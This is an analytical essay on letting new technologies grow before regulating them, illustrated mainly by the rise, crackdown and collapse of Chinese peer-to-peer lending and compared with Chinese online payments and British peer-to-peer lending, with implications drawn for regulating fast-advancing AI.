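# Tolerate-then-tighten regulation and rapidly advancing AI

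## What tolerate-then-tighten regulation is

In tolerate-then-tighten regulation, a government lets a new technology grow under few or no specific rules, then imposes strict ones after harm appears. Regulators who act before anyone knows the effects of a technology may forbid the wrong things, but if they wait for evidence, firms and users may come to depend on the technology so heavily that changing it is slow and expensive. The choice between acting early and waiting is harder than usual with artificial intelligence, because the systems improve within months and some of the harms people fear might be impossible to undo.

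The British scholar David Collingridge wrote the best-known statement of this choice in 1980. Early in a technology's life, he wrote, control is possible but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) criticizes people who cite the passage for rarely engaging with the rest of his work, which has much to say about living with the problem.

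Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could reverse cheaply. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody could estimate that cost beforehand, he favoured options with low fixed costs, since a mistake would then waste less money. He also listed signs that a technology would be hard to correct, such as long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle, all of which took years to build. Software can become hard to withdraw much faster, because copying it costs almost nothing, so AI may be harder to correct than his signs would indicate.

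Genus and Stirling report that later critics found the split between early and late too simple, since a lot of design and adjustment happens in between. The same criticism applies to tolerate-then-tighten regulation, which includes very little planning for the period between tolerating and tightening.

### From tolerance to tightening

The approach usually moves through tolerance, growth, warning, delay and tightening. Chinese ride-hailing is an example, which the legal scholar Liu Quan (2022) outlines in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, an article on the legal logic of China's approach to the digital economy. At first anyone with a driving licence and a car could register on a platform. The industry grew quickly, and platforms fought subsidy and price wars. In 2016 the government began to require separate permits for the platform, the driver and the vehicle. Some cities added conditions on the driver's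 household registration and education, or on the car's engine size. These rules poorly matched what passengers wanted, and many cars kept operating without permits.

Response delay measures the speed of regulation as the time from the first credible warning to the day a rule changes behaviour. For many Chinese drivers, that day came well after the rule's publication, if it came at all.

Warnings can also fail, because a government that waits for harm to appear relies on someone to notice it and on others to believe them. Collingridge worried about fields dominated by a few experts, and Genus and Stirling give the example of lead in the 1930s, when one leading scientist's findings established an erroneous threshold for safe exposure.

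### Trials, sandboxes, forbearance and neglect

People often confuse several different ways of letting a technology grow. One is a designed trial, in which rule-makers decide in advance what they will review and when. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked this way. *Global Experimentalist Governance* (De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2014) describes how the parties agreed on a first schedule of cuts, reported their production of and trade in the chemicals every year, and reassessed the controls every four years with panels of experts. The treaty was restrictive from the start, so planned reviews do not require lax initial rules.

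A regulatory sandbox is a narrower approach in which selected firms test products under supervision and relaxed rules. The tests are limited in scale and time, so a product that fails affects a known group of people. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the model for financial technology in 2016. Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci (2018), in *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence*, list its default terms. A test should last three to six months and involve enough customers to yield statistically useful data, with safeguards agreed in advance. The firm must tell those customers about the test and any compensation available.

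Forbearance means that a regulator has powers and chooses not to use them. Chinese provinces have done this openly. Liu cites a 2021 list from Shanxi of 81 market-regulation penalties that officials would waive, and a 2018 policy in Jilin that gave firms in new industries an observation period of one to two years. An observation period goes beyond forbearance and comes close to a designed trial if officials use it to collect evidence before deciding what to do.

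Under plain neglect, regulators have made no decision about a technology and are not monitoring it. China's early experience with facial recognition looks rather like neglect, since companies used the technology widely for years while the country had no rules specific to it. But outsiders can't easily tell neglect from forbearance, because inaction leaves few records. The most practical check is whether officials wrote down, before the technology spread, what they would monitor and what would make them change course.

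### Experimentalist governance

The fullest theory of the designed trial goes by the name of experimentalist governance. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define it by four elements:

1. Central and local bodies, with outside stakeholders, set provisional goals and ways of measuring progress towards them.
2. Local units get broad discretion to pursue those goals as they see fit.
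3. In return, the local units report regularly and submit to a peer review, which compares their results with those of units using other means.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the decision-making procedures in response to the reviews.

An earlier essay, Sabel and Zeitlin's *Learning from Difference* (2007), treats these elements as functions that many different institutions could perform, so a country would not need to copy the European agencies the theory grew out of. Where peer review appears to carry no sanctions, Sabel and Zeitlin usually found another process in the same policy area in which non-compliance had severe consequences. De Búrca and colleagues use the term "penalty default" for an outcome nobody wants that takes effect if the parties refuse to cooperate. Threats of trade sanctions served this purpose in the early years of the Montreal Protocol.

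Tolerate-then-tighten regulation gives firms freedom to experiment but rarely requires them to give the regulator regular data in exchange. Where cities or provinces follow different policies, often nobody compares the results. The goals tend to be loose, such as growth or innovation, with no measure of acceptable harm. Regulators eventually revise the rules, but only when a scandal or an accident prompts them to.

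Experimentalism, however, is not a proven alternative. Sabel and Zeitlin wrote in 2007 that the available evidence did not allow a comprehensive assessment of its effectiveness, and De Búrca and colleagues expressly leave success and failure aside. Tony Ditta describes one of the more encouraging examples on Harvard Kennedy School's website, ARPA-E, the US agency that funds energy research. The agency tracks its projects closely, revises their goals and ends projects that keep missing them, and its projects produce more patents than others in the same department. But ARPA-E is a funder and can end a project by ceasing to pay for it, which a regulator cannot do with a product that has millions of users.

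A deeper limit is that, for some technologies, a problem from one phase may no longer be correctable when the next begins. Sabel and Zeitlin count participants' ability to correct one phase's problems in the next among the method's virtues, but this ability depends on the problems remaining correctable.

### China's "inclusive and prudent" formula

China has an official doctrine for this kind of regulation, *baorong shenshen*, translated as "inclusive and prudent" or "accommodative and prudential". Liu traces the idea to a State Council document of May 2016, which allowed officials to monitor new online businesses they could not yet judge and let them develop first, but required strict regulation where the potential risk was large. The full phrase followed in January 2017. That June, Premier Li Keqiang told ministers that the messaging platform WeChat could not have succeeded under old-fashioned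 regulation, according to *Premier Li urges inclusive attitude to further promote sharing economy* (2017), a report on the central government's website. The doctrine has had legal force since January 2020 under Article 55 of a national regulation on the business environment.

Li explained inclusiveness and prudence at a press conference that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Premier Li meets the press* (2019). He justified inclusiveness by arguing that people have much more to learn about a new thing than they already know, so it deserves a good chance to grow while the government corrects problems. Prudence, in his account, means drawing a clear line at public safety. He rejected both leaving new businesses alone and "shutting them down as soon as problems appear". Liu likewise holds that growth and rules should advance together, and denies that the doctrine means developing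 first and regulating afterwards.

On paper, then, the Chinese doctrine is close to the opposite of tolerate-then-tighten, but practice has not always matched it. Liu finds that officials were too tolerant and not prudent enough in their early handling of ride-hailing and of peer-to-peer lending, which ended in heavy losses for investors. One problem is that Article 55 obliges officials to leave new industries enough room to develop, but there is no objective measure of "enough". Another is that some officials, Liu writes, would rather over-regulate than have a superior later find them too tolerant. That may help explain the pattern described in The Economist's column *China knows that governing new tech can be harder than inventing it* (2026), in which officials who step in late tend to over-correct. A sudden, broad turn to enforcement of this kind is called a crackdown.

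Liu argues that if a business crosses a safety line during its observation period, regulators should step in at once without waiting for the period to end. Such a line could become a tripwire, meaning a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated action. It would first need a number or a test, and a named official with a duty to act. The need for tripwires is growing because the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* calls for faster adoption of AI in almost every industry between 2025 and 2035.

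### The argument over waiting

Supporters of tolerance point out that rules written in ignorance work badly, because officials rely on existing categories that do not fit something new. In Jinan, transport officials fined a ride-hailing driver 20,000 yuan for running an unlicensed taxi. The appeal court agreed that the driver had broken the rules but cancelled the penalty, partly because the service met a real need and did little harm. Fenwick and colleagues add that regulators who see themselves as gatekeepers tend to define success as avoiding catastrophe, which biases them towards caution. They recommend that regulators treat every rule as provisional.

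Letting people use a product also reveals things no committee could work out beforehand, such as which failures are common and what people do with the product. This seems to be the best argument for waiting, but it holds only where somebody gathers that knowledge. The WeChat story is weaker support than it looks, because it is a single success, chosen afterwards by a politician defending the policy, and doesn't show how often tolerance turns out well.

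However, too much harm may be done while regulators wait and learn. By the time China's personal information law of 2021 gave facial data special protection, companies had already collected a great deal of it, and people cannot change their faces as they would a password. Liu also cites American legal scholars who warn that once a technology is stable and has many users, the public may resist regulating it even when the harm is plain and widespread, and late intervention can become weak or impossible. Competition makes the problem worse. Collingridge thought that rivalry between firms or nations narrows the options people will consider, until everyone is racing to improve the same technology instead of looking for alternatives.

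How well this approach works therefore depends largely on how much harm a mistake does and who can repair it. Badly parked shared bicycles do little lasting harm because a city can move them. If an open-weight AI model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, proves dangerous, nobody can recall the copies. Early strictness also does harm by keeping some services and firms from ever starting, which is easy to overlook because no identifiable person suffers it. A government can loosen a strict rule later, but whether it can still tighten a loose one depends on what has happened in the meantime.

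### What "safely" means

Tolerate-then-tighten can govern a technology safely only if three conditions hold. The first is that harm stays bounded, meaning that society can absorb and mostly repair the worst that happens during the tolerant period. Irreversible harm, which continues or resists repair after the activity stops, weighs heavily against this condition even when it starts small.

Warning must come in time, and whether it does depends on how fast the harm grows relative to how fast the government responds. If a harm doubles every *d* months and the response delay is *R* months, the harm grows by a factor of 2^(*R*/*d*) between the warning and the effective rule. With a delay of two years, a harm that doubles every two years will be twice as large when the rule takes effect, and one that doubles every six months will be sixteen times as large. A government that responds fast enough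 for the first harm could be far too slow for the second.

The regulator must also still be able to tighten the rules after the industry has grown. That requires legal authority, political backing against an industry that has become rich and popular, enough expertise to know what to order, and a technology that can still be controlled.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether AI can meet these conditions. Histories of earlier technologies can show how warnings get lost and how long delays last, but historians pick memorable cases, so histories are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. Statistical studies of pilots, sandboxes and supervision can estimate average effects on measured outcomes, but rare disasters barely affect averages. Economic models can show when waiting for information is worth the risk, given assumptions about learning and damage that the models cannot confirm. Tests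 and incident records from AI systems can provide some of the missing numbers, especially how quickly dangerous abilities arrive, and can show whether anyone can withdraw those abilities. The policy record in the United States and China can show what leads governments to tighten regulation and how far they go. Banks, drug trials and AI companies already use tripwires, and their experience is the nearest thing to a test of whether people keep commitments they made in advance once doing so becomes burdensome.

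## The rise and collapse of peer-to-peer lending in China

China let online peer-to-peer lending grow for eight years under almost no specific rules, spent the next five trying to control it, and ended up with no platforms. Between 2013 and 2018, the Chinese market was bigger than the rest of the world's combined. When it closed, investors had still not been repaid more than 800 billion yuan (about $115 billion). Officials had warned about the business as early as 2011, so the case is interesting mainly for the years between the first warning and a rule that worked.

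### How a matching service became a bank

A peer-to-peer lending platform is a website that matches savers with people or small firms who want to borrow. It checks the borrower, lists the loan, passes on the payments and charges a fee. The saver owns the loan and takes the loss if the borrower defaults, with no claim on the platform. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics explained in Caixin's *A Run on Peer-to-Peer Platforms Shouldn't Be Possible* (2018) that savers can't start a run on such a platform as they can on a bank. A saver who funds a twelve-month loan can't demand the money back after three months.

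Most Chinese platforms abandoned this model to attract investors. *PS14 Lessons from the rise and fall of Chinese peer-to-peer lending* (Chen, Kavuri and Milne, 2021) describes how platforms began to guarantee the lender's principal and interest, either from their own funds or through an associated guarantee company. Platforms often made the loans themselves too, so borrowers and lenders had contracts with the platform rather than with each other. Some pooled investors' money and put short-term savings into long-term loans. A platform that did all this operated as a bank without a bank's capital or supervision.

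In mid-2014 the average platform had registered capital of about 24 million yuan, and most had between 5 and 20 million. If a platform with 20 million yuan of capital guarantees a billion yuan of loans, losses of 2 per cent use up all its capital. It can then ask its shareholders for help or pay its old investors with money from new ones, which is a Ponzi scheme. An honest but badly run platform could become fraudulent this way, although many platforms were scams from the start.

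People in the business understood the risks. *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation?* (Chen, Deakin and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with executives, lawyers, judges and officials in 2017 and 2018. One executive described a well-known platform that charged borrowers 30 per cent a year, paid investors 10 per cent and relied on the difference to cover defaults. The executive also thought a platform that only introduced borrowers to investors was "doomed", because the underwriters who brought in the loans would keep most of the profit and leave the platform to answer to the investors.

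### Warnings and growth, 2007–2015

The first Chinese platform, PPDai, opened in 2007, and there were still only about 50 platforms in 2011. That September the banking regulator told banks that peer-to-peer loans were likely to turn into illegal fund-raising without intensive supervision, according to Xinhua's *Banking watchdog warns of P2P loan risk* (2011).

In 2013 the central bank surveyed lending platforms in Hunan, Shanghai and Chongqing. Caixin's *Central Bank Raises the Red Flag over P2P Lending Risks* (2013) reported the results that July. Two websites in Chongqing were pooling small investors' money, promising returns of 12 to 20 per cent a year and disclosing little about who received the loans. But a month later the State Council issued two documents encouraging innovation in internet finance. About 800 platforms were operating by the end of 2013, and 1,575 a year later.

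In October 2014 Wang Yanxiu, a department head at the banking regulator, announced what reporters called "red lines". Platforms should not guarantee investments themselves, and a third party such as a bank should hold the money. Zheng and Liu (2014), in *谁踩了P2P红线* ("Who crossed the P2P red line?"), cited insiders who expected 90 per cent of platforms to close if regulators turned such lines into rules.

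The central bank and nine other ministries and commissions issued the first formal policy in July 2015. It made the banking regulator responsible for online lending, but Xu, Taylor and Ren found few specific rules in it in *Wait-and-See or Whack-a-Mole*. The policy mostly set out principles, such as proper and coordinated regulation, and called for "moderately relaxed" policies towards a new industry.

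Five months later the police shut down Ezubao, one of the largest platforms. It had opened in 2014, accepted investments as small as one yuan and promised returns of 9 to 14.6 per cent. It took more than 50 billion yuan from about 900,000 people. *Crime and crisis in China's P2P online lending market* (Huang and Pontell, 2022) cites a former executive who put the share of fake projects at 95 per cent. Ding Ning, Ezubao's founder, bought information about supposed borrowers and used it to invent loans. Ezubao advertised on state television just before the main evening news and held its annual meeting in Beijing's Great Hall of the People, so many investors assumed the government backed it. Its collapse led to protests in 34 cities, according to MERICS's *Chaotic markets meet uninformed investors in China's online finance sector*. A court later sentenced Ding to life in prison, and victims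 recovered about 35 per cent of their losses.

### The crackdown, 2016–2020

On 14 April 2016 the State Council assigned 14 ministries and commissions to a one-year clean-up of internet finance. The China Banking Regulatory Commission's *Interim Measures* (2016) followed on 17 August with detailed rules that confined lending platforms to matching lenders with borrowers, and banned guarantees and deposit-taking. A person could borrow no more than 200,000 yuan on one platform and 1 million across all of them, and a company could borrow five times as much. Platforms also had to keep clients' money at a commercial bank and register with the local financial authority.

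Caixin's *The Fall of Peer-to-Peer Lending in China* describes how some firms responded by turning to "cash loans", which were small, short-term, unsecured loans with annual interest above 1,000 per cent in extreme cases. In April 2017 regulators applied a 36 per cent interest cap to these loans, and in December they stopped licensing new microlenders. Xu and colleagues compare the whole campaign to whack-a-mole, in which a player hits one mole and another pops up.

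Many platforms carried on. Outstanding peer-to-peer loans grew by 43 per cent in the year to June 2018, almost two years after the rules came out. In the middle of that month Guo Shuqing, head of the banking regulator, publicly told investors to prepare to lose their money if an investment promised returns of 10 per cent or more. Outstanding loans fell from over 1.3 trillion yuan in June to under 1 trillion in July, and 243 platforms failed between June and August. Officials in Hangzhou turned two sports stadiums into complaint centres, and security forces rounded up people who planned to protest outside the regulator's head office in Beijing.

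By the end of 2019 only 343 platforms were left. Hunan, Shandong, Henan and Chongqing had announced that none of theirs had passed inspection, and Lufax, the country's largest, had withdrawn from the business. Regulators pressed the others to close or become licensed microlenders. Three remained in early November 2020, according to Caixin's *China's 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020), and by the end of the month there were none. Guo had said in August that platforms still owed more than 800 billion yuan. The police had recovered slightly more than 80 billion yuan by February 2021, according to Tang Ziyi's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021).

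The table shows the industry year by year. Most of its figures originate with Wangdaizhijia, a website that tracked the platforms, as reported in the two papers by Chen and co-authors, in Huang and Pontell, and in Caixin.

| End of year | Platforms operating | Lending during the year (US$ billion) | Platforms failed or in trouble (cumulative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 50 | 0.5 | – |
| 2012 | 200 | 3.2 | – |
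| 2013 | 800 | 15.9 | 94 |
| 2014 | 1,575 | 37.9 | 395 |
| 2015 | 2,595 | 147.3 | 1,686 |
| 2016 | 2,448 | 309.6 | 3,407 |
| 2017 | 1,883 (March 2018) | 415 | 4,129 |
| 2018 | 1,021 | 272.5 | 5,417 |
| 2019 | 343 | 139.7 | 6,141 (includes ordinary closures) |
| 2020 | 0 | – | – |

### How many platforms there were

Published counts of platforms differ widely, even for the starting point at the end of 2013. Wangdaizhijia counted about 800, and a rival tracker used by Wang Huijuan (2014) counted 523. The central bank's annual report gave just over 350, according to Peng Wang (2014) in *Internet finance*. Platforms did not then have to register with a financial regulator, so each of these bodies could count only the ones it found.

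The number of platforms in operation peaked in late 2015, with estimates ranging from 2,595 to more than 3,600. Several of these estimates come from Wangdaizhijia, which probably revised its data as it discovered more platforms. Xu and colleagues give a much higher peak of about 5,970 in 2017. This is almost certainly the number that had ever opened, since 4,129 platforms had failed or got into trouble by the end of that year and 1,883 were still operating the following March, for a total of roughly 6,000. The regulator's own figure of "about 5,000" at the peak may also be a running total. Huang and Pontell report more than 10,000 launches in all, which presumably includes many firms too small or short-lived for the trackers to notice. About 3,500 is a reasonable estimate of how many platforms were operating at once.

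### Why competition favoured guarantees

*Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?*, by Gu, Gui and Huang, published by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, presents an economic model of the move to guarantees. In the model, *n* platforms compete for a fixed pool of savings. Each can act as a pure matching service, which earns a small fee *f* on every yuan and carries no risk, or it can guarantee to repay investors *r* per yuan. The regulator has enough staff to monitor only *l* platforms. A guarantee platform lends the money out and repays its investors while it can if it is monitored, but runs off with the money if it is not.

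If every platform offers guarantees, each has a chance of *l*/*n* of being under observation. Its expected profit on each yuan is then

(1 − *l*/*n*) + (*l*/*n*) × (*qr* + *f* − *r*),

where *q* is the average chance that a borrower's project succeeds. The first term is the gain from stealing the yuan when nobody is watching. The second is the result of honest business, in which the platform collects *r* from successful borrowers and a fee, but owes *r* to every investor.

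Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the projects succeed, the fee is 0.05 yuan and the promised repayment is 1.10 yuan. An honest guarantee then loses 0.50 yuan on every yuan. If the regulator can monitor 100 platforms and there are 120, a platform that offers guarantees can expect to lose 0.25 yuan, so platforms prefer the fee. With 200 platforms, it can expect to make 0.25 yuan, five times the fee. Platforms switch to guarantees when there are about 158 of them. In the full model they switch sooner, because having more platforms leaves each with less money to lend, which drives away the weakest borrowers and makes guarantees less costly.

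If some investors naively believe that platforms always honour their guarantees, they will refuse to lend without one, and the switch happens with fewer competitors. Informing investors after the switch may not help, because those who learn the truth withdraw their money and more platforms fail. Gu and colleagues conclude that a regulator with a small staff should restrict entry and enforce the rules strictly on the few firms it admits.

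The timing fits this explanation. PPDai and a handful of other platforms only matched borrowers with lenders until about 2012. Guarantees spread as hundreds of competitors arrived, and by 2016 almost every platform offered one. But this is weak evidence, because the pattern would be the same under a simpler explanation, that platforms copied whatever customers liked and nobody stopped them.

Many unsupervised platforms failed without any recorded fraud. *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?* (Huang, 2022), a summary for general readers, breaks down 6,292 recorded collapses by cause. The owners had absconded in 19 per cent of them, and regulators were investigating fraud in another 6 per cent. Most of the rest closed because the owner gave up, the money ran out or the business stopped operating. Fraud was far more common among the largest failures. Of the 30 platforms that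 failed with more than a billion yuan unpaid, 27 involved convictions for financial fraud.

### Did the rules come too late?

The banking regulator issued a warning in September 2011, almost five years before the detailed rules of August 2016. Many platforms kept offering guarantees until the run of 2018, so the response delay was closer to seven years. Annual lending rose from $0.5 billion in 2011 to $147 billion in 2015, doubling about every six months.

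Early action would have cost far less. Outstanding loans totaled 26.8 billion yuan at the end of 2013. If the government had closed every platform then and investors had lost everything, they would have lost about a thirtieth of the sum still unpaid in 2020.

The delay was partly deliberate. Chen, Kavuri and Milne think officials left the sector alone after 2012 because they wanted a new source of credit for small firms, especially after a crisis in informal lending that began in the city of Wenzhou in 2011. Officials also thought the sector was too small to be dangerous and that they could close it down if necessary. They were able to close it, but they had badly underestimated the harm this would do. Their tolerance also added to the harm, because investors took the government's enthusiasm for online business as an endorsement of the platforms and expected a rescue if anything went wrong.

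A good objection to blaming late rules is that officials could have acted against the worst platforms in 2013 under existing law. Caixin's editorial *P2P Lending Might Have Disappeared, But the Risks Exposed by Its Collapse Haven't* (2020) pointed out that Chinese law already prohibited taking deposits illegally and raising funds by fraud, and that people knew at the time that many platforms were doing both. Caixin's *P2P Crisis Highlights Need for Regulatory Rethink, Advisers Say* (2019) gives some evidence that officials rarely acted. Police had sent Shanghai prosecutors hundreds of cases of these two crimes in which no agency had ever imposed an administrative penalty.

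### Vague rules and weak enforcement

Enforcement was weak partly because almost nobody was responsible for it. A senior official described the industry to Chorzempa in 2015 as a hot potato that no regulator wanted. The banking regulator had two or three full-time staff working out how to regulate thousands of platforms. An official in Wenzhou told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that even in 2015 the regulator knew little about what the platforms were doing. This seems to conflict with the editorial's claim that the abuses were well known, but both could be true, since regulators could have known that abuse was common without knowing which firms to stop.

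Daily supervision fell to local governments, which had their own reasons to be lenient. Chorzempa visited one platform, backed by a local government, whose staff openly admitted that it financed official projects the banks refused to fund. A supposedly independent company guaranteed its loans from the same government-owned offices. Local officials also had to oversee firms that lent nationwide. *The Fall of Online P2P Lending in China* (Huang and Wang, 2021) attributes much of the failure to this division of labour, along with a central government that was passive at first and heavy-handed later.

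The new rules of August 2016 explicitly banned guarantees, so vagueness explains less of what happened afterwards. The problem was registration. A lawyer in Shenzhen said that platforms there needed approval from seven government departments. They also had to keep clients' money at a bank with a local subsidiary, which ruled out small banks, and large banks had little interest in the work. Other interviewees said that annual custody fees rose from 100,000–200,000 yuan to 1–2 million yuan. The registration deadline moved from June to December 2018, and in April 2019 the press obtained a new scheme that the government never officially published. These obstacles meant that even honest platforms could fail to comply, and they gave dishonest platforms little reason to try.

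Late rules and weak enforcement are hard to separate, because each year of growth made enforcement more painful. If insiders were right in 2014 that nine in ten platforms would not survive proper rules, enforcing such rules meant mass failures and angry savers, and by 2018 there were far more savers. Chorzempa thought regulators understood this, which probably explains why a clearly written ban had so little effect for almost two years.

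### Whether the crackdown increased the losses

The worst failures came after the government tightened regulation. By Wangdaizhijia's count, failed platforms had affected 576,000 investors and 33 billion yuan in loans by the end of 2017. A year later, the totals were 2.15 million investors and 177 billion yuan. Taken at face value, these figures place about four-fifths of the affected loans, by value, in 2018.

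But the series can't be complete. Its total for the end of 2015 is 272,000 investors, fewer than a third of Ezubao's victims, and its final sum is far below the 800 billion yuan that Guo reported. It also records when platforms collapsed, which may be long after the money had gone. At Ezubao, much of the loss occurred when Ding and his colleagues spent the investors' money, before the police action revealed it. Nearly 1,700 platforms had already failed or got into trouble before the 2016 campaign began.

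A crackdown could still have created new losses at platforms that had made real loans. Many borrowers repaid old loans by taking out new ones elsewhere, so they defaulted once other platforms stopped lending. Some who could pay stopped, perhaps because they expected the platform to close before it could sue them. By May 2019 an industry association in Beijing had published the names of more than 120,000 such "malicious" borrowers. These defaults drained the reserves behind the guarantees, which frightened more investors into withdrawing and brought down platforms that might otherwise have survived. The changing registration rules worsened both the withdrawals and the defaults, since neither investors nor borrowers could tell which platforms would be allowed to keep operating.

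The crackdown probably added to the losses, though the totals are not enough to determine by how much. Estimating its effect would require econometric studies that compare similar platforms under different degrees of enforcement. Huang and Wang attribute the collapse essentially to bad regulation rather than business failure, while Huang and Pontell consider fraud a main cause. The fraud convictions at 27 of the 30 largest failures support Huang and Pontell's view, at least for the biggest losses.

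Still, waiting longer would probably have led to a bigger run, because loans were growing by 43 per cent a year and Ponzi schemes need new money constantly. In principle, the government could have managed a more orderly closure, with fixed deadlines and an early decision about which platforms could stay. Chen, Deakin and colleagues doubt that regulators had that option by the end, because sorting honest platforms from illegal banks and Ponzi schemes would have taken too long and carried too much political risk.

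### What borrowers and banks gained

The platforms also met a real need, because China's state-owned banks prefer to lend to state companies and large private firms. In one survey, only 14 per cent of small Chinese firms had a bank loan or a line of credit. Business borrowers, mostly small firms, received between 20 and 40 per cent of peer-to-peer lending in 2015. Nearly 60 per cent of the PPDai members who answered another survey had never borrowed before. The platforms' interest rates were well below those of informal private lenders, who typically charged about 20 per cent. In the month that Ezubao failed, Project Syndicate's *China's Online Financial Sector Comes of Age* suggested that this kind of lending might be crucial to deepening the financial sector, though it also warned of serious risks.

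Zhang Huaqiao (2020), in *Collapse of China's disgraced P2P sector offers important lessons*, an essay for Nikkei Asia, defended the platforms after most of them had gone. He argued that competition from them pushed banks to improve their online services and take consumer lending seriously, and that the scandals taught millions of people about financial risk. Zhang had an interest in the subject as vice-chairman of a debt-collection company, but he conceded that the model may never have been sustainable. He estimated that a platform needed to charge roughly 100 per cent a year to break even on a three-month loan of 5,000 yuan.

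That concession weakens the defence, because if platforms were lending too cheaply to cover defaults, savers were unknowingly paying for part of the benefit to borrowers. The improvement in banking is more likely to have lasted, but banks were also facing competition from large technology companies, and Zhang gives no way to separate the two effects.

### How far the case carries

*Regulatory Experimentation in China's Peer-to-Peer Lending Market* (Zhou and Xiao, 2022) describes the episode as an experiment in which regulation was first absent, then adaptive, then aggressive. Regulators changed their approach as they learned, but they left out most of the elements of experimentalist governance that make an experiment informative. Platforms did not have to send regulators live data on their operations until after the 2016 rules, when thousands had already opened. Officials also apparently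 did not decide in advance how much loss they would accept or when they would review the policy.

China's experience with peer-to-peer lending shows that a government can receive early warnings and have laws it could use, yet still let an industry grow until every way of stopping it is expensive. The case is weak evidence of how often tolerance ends this way, because it is famous for having failed. The same government was also lenient with online payments, which survived, and Britain regulated its peer-to-peer platforms without closing them all. Several causes of the collapse were particular to China, such as low interest on bank deposits and a widespread belief that the state would cover losses.

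The harm was also unusually manageable. Outstanding loans in 2018 were less than 1 per cent of bank lending, and the failures did not spread to the wider financial system. Closing the platforms stopped them from taking new money. A government can in principle repay people who have lost savings, even years later, and China could probably have afforded to do so. But by February 2021 the police had recovered only 80 billion yuan, about a tenth of what investors were owed. For *China's P2P purge leaves millions of victims out in the cold*, Frank Tang interviewed a woman whose mother had put the family's savings of more than a million yuan into one platform. Local government agencies in Beijing had rejected all her petitions, and nobody could tell her when, or whether, she would get the money back.

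## Four comparison cases: payments, British lending, e-cigarettes and robotaxis

Studying only famous failures like China's lending collapse would make tolerance look more dangerous than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments leave 100 new industries alone and ten end in disaster. Officials ignored an early warning in nine of those ten, but also in 80 of the 90 industries that turned out well. About 10 per cent of the industries with an ignored warning therefore ended in disaster, against 9 per cent of the others, so ignoring the warning made almost no difference. A historian who studied only the ten disasters could not discover this.

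A partial remedy is to look at cases that ended differently. Chinese online payments grew with few rules and continued to do well after regulators tightened them. British peer-to-peer lending had some failures and modest losses. American e-cigarettes reached millions of teenagers before the government acted. California's robotaxis grew under permits that the state could suspend.

### Chinese online payments

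Payments in China are the closest comparison with lending there, because both businesses grew under officials with the same relaxed view of internet finance. Xu and colleagues trace Alipay, now one of the two dominant payment services, to the early 2000s. No bank would work with its founder, Jack Ma, on a new payment system, so he built one without the banks. The business grew quickly when the SARS epidemic of 2003 kept people at home and shopping online.

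The People's Bank of China, the central bank, circulated draft rules for payment firms in 2005 but did not finish them until 2010. From September of that year, payment firms needed a licence, and those operating nationwide needed at least 100 million yuan in capital. Under the rules, customers' balances did not belong to the firm, which had to keep them at a commercial bank. The first 27 firms received licences in May 2011.

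Some firms misused the money anyway. When the central bank tightened the rules again in January 2017, it listed three cases from 2014, with shortfalls of about 54 million, 600 million and 780 million yuan. It ordered payment firms to move roughly a fifth of their customers' balances into accounts under its control that April, then raised the share in steps to 100 per cent by January 2019. Under this full reserve, a payment firm can't lend or invest the money, so customers can get it back even if the firm fails.

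The central bank took five years to turn its first draft into a rule, and more than four to get from the 2014 cases to full reserve. The industry also grew quickly. Over six days at the Spring Festival of 2016, WeChat users sent about 32 billion digital "red packets" of money, more than six times the number of transactions PayPal handled in all of 2015. Yet the three shortfalls totalled about 1.4 billion yuan, when payment firms held more than 460 billion yuan for their customers, while lending platforms left more than 800 billion yuan unpaid.

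One reason for the difference is that licensing came before most of the growth, so the central bank knew which firms it was dealing with. Another, which has little to do with regulation, is that a payment firm holds money only while it passes from one person to another, so it can keep all of it in reserve and still run its main business. The Chinese government could therefore make payments safe by requiring full reserves. The same rule would have abolished platform lending, because a lending platform has to hand the money to a borrower.

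### British peer-to-peer lending

Britain's first lending platform, Zopa, opened in 2005, and the industry had no rules of its own until 1 April 2014, when the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began to regulate it. The FCA promised at the outset to review its rules as the market developed. It reviewed them in February 2015 and saw no need for change, according to barristers at Gough Square Chambers.

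By December 2016 the FCA had changed its mind. It found that investors struggled to judge the risks and that some platforms had poor plans for repaying them if the platform failed. Some platforms also kept reserve funds to cover defaults, and investors might not understand the risks of these funds. The FCA planned to consult on new rules in 2017 but did so in 2018, according to a Treasury minister's answer to Parliament (Rigby, 2026, *Lendy*). Under the final rules, published on 4 June 2019, new retail investors who had not taken financial advice could put no more than 10 per cent of their investable assets into peer-to-peer loans, and platforms had to check that customers understood the product. Platforms had until 9 December to comply, three years after the FCA's warning.

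Lendy, a platform for property loans, collapsed less than two weeks before the new rules came out, though the FCA had started work on them long before the collapse. The FCA's *Lendy Ltd* (2019), a letter to a member of the House of Lords, describes how it handled the firm. Lendy was already in business when regulation began, so it received an interim permission, on which it operated for more than four years. The FCA found problems with the information Lendy gave investors and agreed a plan to correct them, then fully authorised the firm in July 2018. That November it required Lendy to report most payments above £5,000. It put the firm on a watchlist in January 2019, took control of its payments after short-notice visits in April, and asked a court to appoint liquidators in May.

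Lendy's 9,000 investors were owed nearly £152 million, according to Miller's article for the accountants' institute ICAEW, *What happened to peer-to-peer lending*, but *UK P2P Platform Lendy Collapse Has Investors Concerned* (Renton, 2019) gives 20,000 investors and £165 million. Other failures were smaller or of similar size. Collateral, which failed in 2018, had loan books of about £16.5 million (*P2P administration costs rack up*, Alternative Credit Investor, 2023). FundingSecure failed in October 2019, and by April 2024 its administrators had recovered about £50 million from its loans (*FundingSecure administration extended by another year*, Alternative Credit Investor, 2024).

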